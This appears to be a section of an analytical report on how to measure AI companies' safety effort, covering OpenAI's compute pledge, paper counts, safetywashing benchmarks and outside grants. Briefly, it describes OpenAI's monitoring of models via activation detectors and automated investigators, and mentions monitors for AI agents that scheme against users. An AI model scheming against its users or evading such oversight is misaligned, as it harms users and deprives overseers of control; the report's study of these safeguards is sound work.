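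Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it had secured by July 2023. If the amount was close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, the pledged fifth was about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That equals 1.2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the pledge covered only one year's use of those chips, spread over four years, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that computation in a little over four days.

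### A share of which compute

The calculations so far divide safety compute by all of a company's compute. That total includes inference, the running of finished models, mostly to answer customers. According to figures Epoch AI cites, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (including training), while research and development took a larger share in 2024. If a company's product becomes popular and inference takes up more of its compute, safety's share of the total will fall even if its share of research compute stays the same.

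Research compute also covers much more than the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares what companies spent on all research compute with what they spent on final runs. In 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

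Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent $100 million on compute for safety research in 2024. That would be about 1.5% of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute, 2% of its spending on research compute and 21% of its spending on final training runs. A spokesperson could correctly say that the company spent a fifth as much on safety research as on training its released models, while a critic could correctly say that safety received under 2% of its compute.

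Research compute is usually the best of these totals for judging whether a company prioritises safety research, because it includes the other experiments that the same chips could have run. Final training compute is a poor comparison because it leaves out most capability research and varies between companies for reasons unrelated to safety. If MiniMax and OpenAI each gave 2% of their research compute to safety, MiniMax could report 9% of its final training compute and OpenAI 21%. Total compute is still useful to know, since a company can choose to serve fewer customers to do more research of every kind.

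Leike preferred to compare the promise with the compute OpenAI had previously given to alignment, and told Wiblin it was much more than a threefold increase. By that standard, a company could triple its alignment compute and keep its promise even as its capability compute grew faster. The comparison also makes the Superalignment team's reported 1–2% look worse. If the promised 20% was, for example, ten times alignment's previous share, that share was 2%, and the team got no increase.

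The share given to safety can also depend on whether compute is measured in dollars or in calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail or wait and researchers stop to debug them. A safety team that runs many small experiments may therefore account for 3% of a company's compute bill but less than 3% of its calculations. Chip-hours are probably the fairest unit, since an idle chip in one team's allocation is still unavailable to the others.

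### Monitoring compute is not research compute

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the systems that monitor its models while they work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, a share that varies a good deal by type of work. This monitoring does not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise, though the shared 20% figure makes the two easy to confuse.

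The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

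OpenAI's safety monitoring is an expensive safeguard, and the company won't bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Developing the detectors was research, and so is studying what they catch. But most of the compute goes to running the detectors, which doesn't teach anyone how to build better ones, so it isn't research, just as a hospital's routine scans aren't medical research.

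The percentage is also a share of the compute being monitored, not of the company's total. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a certain level of capability. For its Astra model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and monitors 100 units of inference. Monitoring uses 20 units, or 2% of the total. If the company grows to 3,000 units the next year and monitors 400, monitoring uses 80 units, or 2.7%. Its safety compute has quadrupled, though it may be doing no more safety research than before.

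Whether this spending counts toward the 20% promise depends on which wording of the promise one uses. It mostly wouldn't count under the 2023 wording, because OpenAI promised compute for solving a research problem and listed the safety of current models separately. It could count under Altman's wording, "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI hasn't said that it counts monitoring toward the 20%. In the August statement, it discussed alignment research under a separate heading, where it promised to keep investing "aggressively" but gave no amount.

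The same statement contains better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the 20% figure does. After the attack, OpenAI stopped many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it said it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. Because places on those systems were limited, this meant ranking safety research above other work. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, though, and don't know how many jobs were involved.

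### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

No developer appears to have published the share of its compute that went to safety research in either year. *Research acceleration* comes closest, with charts showing how OpenAI's use of chips for reinforcement learning changed during the summer of 2026. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute in experiments with Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

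The majority figure does not show that OpenAI's overall safety share was high, because it covers one class of model and one kind of training for under three weeks, when OpenAI had paused much of its other work. Pausing ordinary experiments raises the share going to safety even if the company runs no additional safety experiments. Many of these runs also tested security controls, which is closer to ordinary security work than to alignment research.

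On August 7 OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, and over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of compute, researchers find another use for it. A pause in training therefore doesn't by itself give safety researchers more chips, and outsiders shouldn't count the chips Astra stopped using as a contribution to safety.

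The charts also show that OpenAI can track its allocation week by week, by class of model, to a tenth of a percentage point. It could also sort the runs by purpose for at least those weeks. So the company probably has, or could assemble, the records needed to calculate a safety share, although it would have to decide which runs count as safety research.

Documents for investors may be a more promising source than voluntary reports. Denain and Wu could make their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and they hoped for more such data from the listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But the figures they used from the Chinese companies didn't separate safety from other research, so filings of this kind can at best provide a reliable total to compare safety spending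 against.

### Safety research that needs little compute

A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little effort. A researcher needs almost no compute to work out on paper how a monitoring scheme could fail, or to read a few hundred transcripts of a model behaving oddly. Researchers can also learn a lot from small models, as Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers showed. If the best ideas in safety research needed this little compute, a company could do everything useful with 1% of its total, and a promise of 20% would mainly encourage waste.

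While defending the promise, Leike told Filan that his team might need "much less" than 20%, or a lot more, and that it still had to learn how to spend the compute wisely. He told Wiblin that no alignment method then available was really ready to run at scale. If so, a low share in the first year could have been sensible.

Leike's plan nevertheless depended on large amounts of compute later. He named three ways to "turn compute into alignment". AI systems could help people check the work of other AI systems, and would do this better with more compute. Automated tools could examine every part of a large model's internals. Eventually, AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, and a company could get more research by running more of them. Interpretability can already require a lot of compute, as Google DeepMind found when it built its Gemma Scope tools.

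How short of compute a safety team seems also depends on the comparison. By the same rough estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, 1–2% would have been between 1,000 and 2,100 H100-equivalents, or about 40 to 80 for each of the Superalignment team's 25 members. Many university researchers would be glad to have that much. The team published a substantial paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. But the team was trying to prepare for models larger than any that existed, and one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

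Agents alone probably don't change safety's share of computing power much. If each of the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI used $600 of agent computation per working day, 250 days a year, the total would be $30 million, or 0.06% of the company's planned compute spending for 2026. At $7,000 a day, it would be $350 million, or 0.7%. These estimates use customer prices, which probably overstate what the computation costs OpenAI. A safety share near 20% would require large experiments or far more agents.

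Safety's share of compute also leaves out money that a company gives to others, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. And a company can raise the share without doing better research, by running a larger version of an experiment when tests on a small model had already settled the question. The most useful supplement would be a record of how much compute safety teams requested, how much they received, and how other research teams' requests fared in the same quarter. A company that gives its safety team 2% may well be supporting it fully if the team asked for 2%, but if the team asked for 10% and other teams got most of what they wanted, the company has given safety research lower priority.

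## Counting published safety papers

Published papers are the easiest of the five proxies to check, since anyone can download them and repeat a count. Three counts of the leading developers' safety papers have come out since 2024. The company that looks best varies between them, mostly because the counting rules differ.

### Three counts and their rules

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites, then searched a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) for titles containing safety terms. To be counted, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to concern safety in a narrow sense, meaning technical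 ways of building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They judged this from titles and abstracts, reading further when unsure. They then sorted the papers into topics by hand and used a language model as a check.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the think tank IAPS, counts 80 papers in its corrected version. The first version counted 61, the figure on IAPS's page for the study, because a fault in the code had excluded relevant papers. The corrected text gives company totals only in a chart. Its heading for interpretability counts 19 papers, but the text below credits Anthropic with 12 of 17. Some papers may still be missing. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, checked a data file from the project and said in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the file lacked about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability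 work from the period.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted far more papers because they used a broader definition and covered more institutions. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer". The papers' authors had to work at one of five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, some of it from Delaney and colleagues' collection.

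The safety papers were then selected in two steps. A keyword filter kept any paper containing at least one word from a long list, which included "safety" and "alignment" but also "testing", "trust" and "evaluation". A language model then checked the remaining papers against a definition that covered a model's whole life cycle and included bias, privacy and policy. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 were classed as safety and reliability papers, and 383 of those came from companies.

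The most recent count is *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), published on Lennart Finke's personal website. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke gave a language model only the titles, and the model estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

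| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2021, Google DeepMind from 2023, all to 2025 |
| Meaning of "safety" | Narrow and technical | Broad, including bias, privacy and policy | Left to the language model |
| Evidence used to classify | Title and abstract, sometimes the whole paper | Title and abstract | Title |
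| Credit for joint papers | All to the first author's company, or to the company that posted the paper | Split by number of authors | All to the company that posted the item |
| Result by company | Anthropic leads in interpretability | Google DeepMind has the most safety papers, Anthropic and OpenAI the most citations | Safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic |
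| Limit the counters stress | Unpublished work | Little data on AI in real use; Meta's website left out | Every item counts the same |

### Why the rankings differ

Google DeepMind leads in the number of papers partly because Strauss and colleagues combined everything labelled "Google" or "DeepMind". After splitting the credit for joint work, they counted 969 generative AI papers of all kinds for Google DeepMind, 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Finke's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are similar, but the Google DeepMind total is only a quarter as large. Delaney and colleagues were stricter still and counted only DeepMind's papers for the period before April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain.

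Google DeepMind does worse when the measure is safety's share of publications, because it also publishes a lot of science. A reader of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that companies freely publish work on biology or weather but keep most of their language-model research to themselves. A laboratory with a large science department therefore has a lower safety share, even if it does as much safety research as its rivals. Google DeepMind's share could soon rise without any new safety research, because it may publish fewer biology papers. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* repeated a Financial Times report from July 2026 that most of the people who wrote the original AlphaFold papers, on predicting the shapes of proteins, had moved to other work within the past year.

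The definition of safety affects the totals at least as much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by whether their keywords came from a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms. It found 2,874 with safety terms only, 2,959 with ethics terms only and 609 with both. Counting only the first group gives less than half the total. Counting all three would add much more to the total of a company with a large fairness team than to that of one that works mainly on interpretability.

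Rules about authorship can also reverse a result. If a paper had ten authors, the first at Anthropic and the other nine at universities, Delaney and colleagues would count it as one Anthropic paper, while Strauss and colleagues would count it as a tenth of one. If instead the first author were at a university and the other nine at Anthropic, and the company hadn't put the paper on its website, Anthropic would get nothing under the first rule and nine-tenths of a paper under the second.

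Even the denominator for safety's share of papers is easy to get wrong. Strauss and colleagues report that safety makes up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Their table lists 1,272 company papers, after they split the credit, in a row called "All Generative AI", and 255 safety papers in another row. The paper's other totals show that the "All" row leaves out the safety papers, so the companies' share is 255 out of 1,527, or 16.7%. Dividing 255 by 1,272 gives 20%, which is too high.

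### Anthropic's falling share

Finke called the downward trend at Anthropic "the biggest surprise in this data" and concluded that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023. But Finke also offered an innocent explanation, which is that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had started to post more. A share falls when its denominator grows, as in this invented company:

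| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety posts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Other posts | 8 | 18 | 36 |
| Safety share | 60% | 40% | 25% |

The company does as much safety research in the third year as in the first, but its share falls by more than half. Even if it had published 50% more safety posts in the third year, for a total of 18, the share would have fallen to 33%. Product announcements are a poor denominator even for judging a pledge to "prioritize" safety research, because writing an announcement takes almost no resources away from that research.

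The second problem, which a reader found, is that Finke's program collected only the safety posts on Anthropic's main research page and missed the many on its separate alignment blog. If the invented company had 12 more safety posts on a second site in the third year, its true share would be 40%. Finke accepted the criticism, said a second version would probably have to include the other blog, and published the language model's classifications so that others could check them.

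The samples are also small. Finke's OpenAI sample averages about six posts a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Fitting a smooth curve reduces the noise by using data from neighbouring years, but Finke noted in the cross-posted version that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Anthropic's sample is larger but still small, averaging 17 posts a year. The trend at Anthropic may accurately describe its main research page, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic does less safety research. A yearly count of safety items from both of its sites would be a better test.

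OpenAI's rising share may overstate the change in its safety effort, because safety papers have become more common across the field. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also accepted nearly three times as many papers, so the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold. A company whose safety output only kept up with the field would therefore show a large increase. Silva and Oduro call their definitions of safety and ethics their main design decision, and a team using other definitions could get quite different percentages from the same papers.

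### Cost, delay and joint work

A count gives every paper the same weight, although the effort behind papers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Two people who spend three weeks on an argument about how a monitoring scheme might fail use six person-weeks of labour. Twenty people who spend nine months on a large interpretability project use about 780, or 130 times as much, not counting the chips. Finke suggested weighting papers by their number of authors, which would reduce the error but make the ratio here only ten to one. Splitting credit among institutions doesn't help, because a paper written entirely inside one company counts as one paper whether it has two authors or twenty.

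Paper counts also depend on publishing habits. A team can double its count by publishing each experiment separately, while a team that puts two years of work into one long paper will seem to have stopped working. This probably matters less when comparing one company's counts over a few years, as long as its habits stay the same.

Papers also appear well after the work is done. If a company halves its safety team in January and its papers usually take nine months to come out, the count will not drop until the autumn. New hires raise the count only after a similar delay. A pledge from May 2024 would hardly have affected Delaney and colleagues' data, which end two months later, even if every signatory had started new projects immediately.

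Joint papers make it harder to tell who did the work and who paid for it. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution. If only one of an author's affiliations is on their list, they choose that one, so a professor who spends four days a week at Oxford and one at Google DeepMind counts entirely as a Google author. Splitting credit by author reduced the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255, so about a third of the credit went to people elsewhere. Author lists also show who employs the researchers, but the employer may not be the funder. If OpenAI pays for an academic's project, the paper adds nothing to OpenAI's count. If a charity pays a student who spends the summer at Anthropic, Anthropic may get the credit.

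### Work that companies don't publish

Delaney and colleagues thought unpublished research could be a significant limitation of their count, for several reasons. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so publishing them helps competitors. Research on resisting attacks can help attackers. Foreign governments may also read the results. Writing a paper takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on the next experiment. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private, so a company's 10 papers on that topic could represent much more work than 10 on interpretability, which is fairly safe to publish.

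Google DeepMind has since made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Certain papers had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

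The last of these matters most for safety, since finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research. None of the three summaries gives the number of delayed papers that were about safety. Finke wrote that safety researchers at DeepMind had privately said it was getting harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand, but it also suggests that safety papers were affected.

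A delay in publishing can look like a fall in effort. If a company publishes ten papers a month and starts holding half of them for six months, it will publish 90 papers in the first year instead of 120, although its researchers have done the same work. In the second year the count returns to 120, and an outsider might think effort has recovered.

Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that secrecy and the company's move into products explain it. But some of the fall may come from incomplete data. Their figures also show notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no competitive reason to stop publishing. Yet the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted about a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023. This pattern would appear if the index was still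 missing some 2024 papers. Google DeepMind's fall was steeper than the others, so part of it is probably real, but less than the raw figures suggest.

Withholding other research can also make a company look more committed to safety. If a company writes 30 safety papers and 70 others, then stops publishing 50 of the others, its published safety share doubles from 30% to 60%. One of Finke's readers argued that this already happens at all the leading companies, which rarely share research that would improve their best models but often publish safety work when it is commercially useful. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability results after about six months. The reader replied that they mostly don't publish them at all, and that only private data could show safety's share of work on the leading models. If the reader is right, no improvement in Finke's method would make the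 published share a reliable measure, although a count of safety papers alone would still have some use.

Staff could in principle tell outsiders what a company has withheld, but their contracts may prevent it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say. Some of the clauses restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to change the older contracts too. These clauses cover criticism of the company, not scientific papers, so they don't lower a paper count, but they make it harder to find out why a paper never appeared.

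### Whether a safety paper advances safety

A company could publish many papers labelled as safety research that mostly report its models becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen by examining safety benchmarks, the standard tests that many such papers use to show progress. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

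The researchers first needed a single measure of capability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, in a table, B, with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the models. If PC₁ is that set of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test results.

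Next they ranked the same models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 100% means the models are in the same order in both rankings and −100% means the order is exactly reversed. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

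| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
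| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a bigger model, publish the result under a title about truthfulness or ethics, and have Finke's method count it as safety research. Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

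However, the study measured benchmarks rather than papers, and a good paper can make sound use of a bad benchmark. For example, the Brier score, which measures whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, so a better score mostly means a more accurate model. But a researcher who compares two calibration methods on the same model can often use the score to isolate calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers tend to abandon such careful practices once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend measures that avoid the problem by design, such as one that keeps only the calibration error, whose correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

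Readers of the researchers' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, raised a more serious objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, so a high correlation could reflect companies' safety work. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show that capability causes safety, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve on their own.

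Later work supports the objection about the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when they averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless, down from 0.85 for the first nine models they tried. In another comparison, safety scores on two benchmarks were negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64) but almost uncorrelated across 18 (0.02).

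They also found that R-Judge's headline score was easy to raise without any judgement. The score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A paper could therefore report a big improvement on this score when the model had only started labelling more records unsafe.

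Newer evidence also supports the negative correlations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more without being attacked. A company can't improve its scores on problems like these just by scaling up, so a paper that reports progress on them is more likely to reflect work on safety itself.

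Ren and colleagues' "around half" refers to the benchmarks they chose, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for papers, so this evidence doesn't justify halving every company's paper count. To estimate that figure, a researcher could draw a random sample of a company's safety papers and check whether the safety result in each one improved while capability stayed the same. This would take far longer than classifying titles and would not work for theoretical papers or for papers that report a new danger instead of fixing one.

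### What citations and topics add

Citation counts measure how much other researchers use a paper, which partly corrects for trivial papers. Ranking developers by citations instead of number of papers changes the order a good deal. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAI's generative AI papers averaged 278 citations, Anthropic's 131, Google DeepMind's 72 and the universities' 22. Google DeepMind had published the most safety and reliability papers, but it ranked third in total citations for them, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

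A handful of papers can dominate a citation total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the citations for an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had been cited about 13,000 times. Including them would have raised the total for all of OpenAI's generative AI papers, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. The paper's method also made chatbots much more useful, and many of the people who cite it are surely building products. Citations take years to accumulate, so they are little help in judging a recent pledge.

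The mix of topics is more useful than the total because it shows which promises the papers could support. Of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. In one paper, researchers deliberately created a misbehaving model to study it. None were about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust or about the risks from many AI systems interacting. The count covers papers published up to July 2024, so companies may have filled some of these gaps since.

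The largest topic is also the one where safety and usefulness are hardest to separate. Delaney and colleagues wrote that the biggest benefit of training on human feedback is a more helpful model, and the benchmarks of human preference in *Safetywashing* correlated strongly with capability. Removing the whole topic would cut the count from 80 papers to 49, but that would go too far because the topic also includes research on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, which was the Superalignment team's main subject. Reporting both numbers is fairer, because the difference shows how much of the count depends on a disputed category.

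The topics of the companies' papers also differ from those in the 2023 White House commitments, whose research clause singles out bias, discrimination and privacy. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, and that almost all research on ethics and bias now came from universities. Privacy is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind publishes a noticeable amount on privacy and security. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

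## Grants and access for outside researchers

Grants are easier to verify than a company's spending on its own research, because the recipient can confirm them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also lists OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its internal alignment budget in this way.

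Individual recipients can also confirm awards, but it takes many of them to confirm a whole programme. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 from OpenAI to study how weak human supervision might improve stronger models. The university doesn't name the programme, but the topic matches the first one listed in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme that the company launched with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. If Ho's award came from that programme, it confirms 1.3% of the $10 million.

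### The main programmes

The AI Safety Fund has the clearest record of payment. It dates from October 2023, and its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and from several philanthropic funders. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million. The fund invited researchers to apply for its first round, but the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* doesn't name them or give a sum. For the second round, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had already received more than $5 million between them. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology, which is working on detecting biological threats. The Forum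 doesn't say how much money is left.

Google's part in these programmes is hard to isolate. The Forum lists the AI Safety Fund's sponsors but not how much each gave. The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers of the Alignment Project, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, but not Google. Google may make other grants on its own.

Anthropic supports individual researchers through fellowships, and planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows to work on AI safety for six months. The 2026 terms offer $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. Fellowships now last four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so each fellow receives about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute. Sixty fellows would cost Anthropic about $7.5 million, as much as OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. But not all fellows work on safety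 any more. Built In lists five workstreams, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's later announcements in 2026 mostly concern young people and public policy. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers up to $5 million for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. The company promised to notify successful applicants by 13 November, but no list of them appears to be public. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, from the same month, commits $2 million to a research network under an international coalition on children's rights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* points out that OpenAI didn't give a research timetable, name the research teams or say how the money would be divided.

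| Programme | Who pays | Sum | Period | Recipients | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and several philanthropic funders | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Invited researchers, then 11 organisations | Second-round recipients have received over $5 million |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Launched while the Superalignment team existed | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students | One OpenAI award of $133,000 fits the topic |
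| Alignment Project | 16 backers | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Since July 2025 | 60 projects so far | The institute confirms OpenAI's contribution but not when it arrived |
| Anthropic fellowships | Anthropic | About $125,000 per fellow | Several four-month cohorts a year | Individual researchers | Anthropic says over 80% of past fellows produced papers |
| Teen development grants | OpenAI | Up to $5 million | Applications closed in October 2026 | Apparently not yet public | Nothing |
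| Research on AI and children | OpenAI | $2 million | Not stated | A research network | Nothing |

The two programmes on young people count towards the White House research commitment, which mentions protecting children, but not towards a promise to work on alignment. Other OpenAI grants are further from safety research. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* promised $1 million in cash for policy projects. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) named several recipients, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* lists money for an Italian mental health platform for teenagers, which is a service rather than research. It also includes a statement of thanks from a recipient that studies age checks, but because this appears on OpenAI's website, it is weaker confirmation than a statement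 on the recipient's website would be.

OpenAI also has a safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, according to PulseAugur's automated news summary *OpenAI launches safety fellowship and strengthens child protection measures*. The summary does not give a budget.

### From the announced sum to the money spent

An announced total can be many times larger than what a company spends in a year, even if the announcement is accurate. Suppose a company announces a $40 million safety research programme:

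| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Announced total | $40 million |
| Take one year of a four-year programme | $10 million |
| Remove the half that a philanthropist pays | $5 million |
| Count $2 million of model credits at the $0.5 million they cost the company | $3.5 million |
| Remove $1 million that no recipient has received yet | $2.5 million |

The company spent a sixteenth of the announced $40 million that year. It may still pay the rest on time, but comparing the full amount with one year of its other costs would badly overstate its effort.

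Joint funds are the easiest to count more than once. If each of the AI Safety Fund's four corporate sponsors reported "a $10 million fund" among its contributions, the reports would add up to $40 million, even though the fund totals $10 million and philanthropic funders paid for part of it. The Superalignment Fast Grants could also be double-counted, on a smaller scale, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Schmidt's share. OpenAI did specify its contribution to the Alignment Project, which is £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total.

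Successive announcements by one fund can also overlap. The Alignment Project launched with over £15 million and later announced £27 million, which includes the first sum. Adding the two figures would count the first sum twice.

Model credits can make the largest difference to the total. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 "grants", each giving a researcher and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus. If a subscription sells for $20 a month and the free use lasts a year, the grants are worth up to $36 million at list price, about as much as the whole Alignment Project. The cost to OpenAI depends on how much the researchers use the service and how many of them would otherwise have paid for it. The offer is open to researchers in every field, so very little of it supports safety research.

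Payment can come long after an announcement. The AI Safety Fund's second round opened in November 2024, and the Forum named the recipients in December 2025. OpenAI wants interim reports on the teen grants in early 2027, so much of that research, and perhaps much of the spending, will happen in the year after the announcement.

### Access to models, data and compute

Some outside researchers receive access instead of money. Anthropic gives free API credits (prepaid use of its models through software) for safety and alignment research. OpenAI subsidises access for researchers who study the risks of AI and how to deploy it responsibly. If $10,000 of credits costs a company $3,000 in computation, the researcher saves $10,000, but only the $3,000 measures the company's effort.

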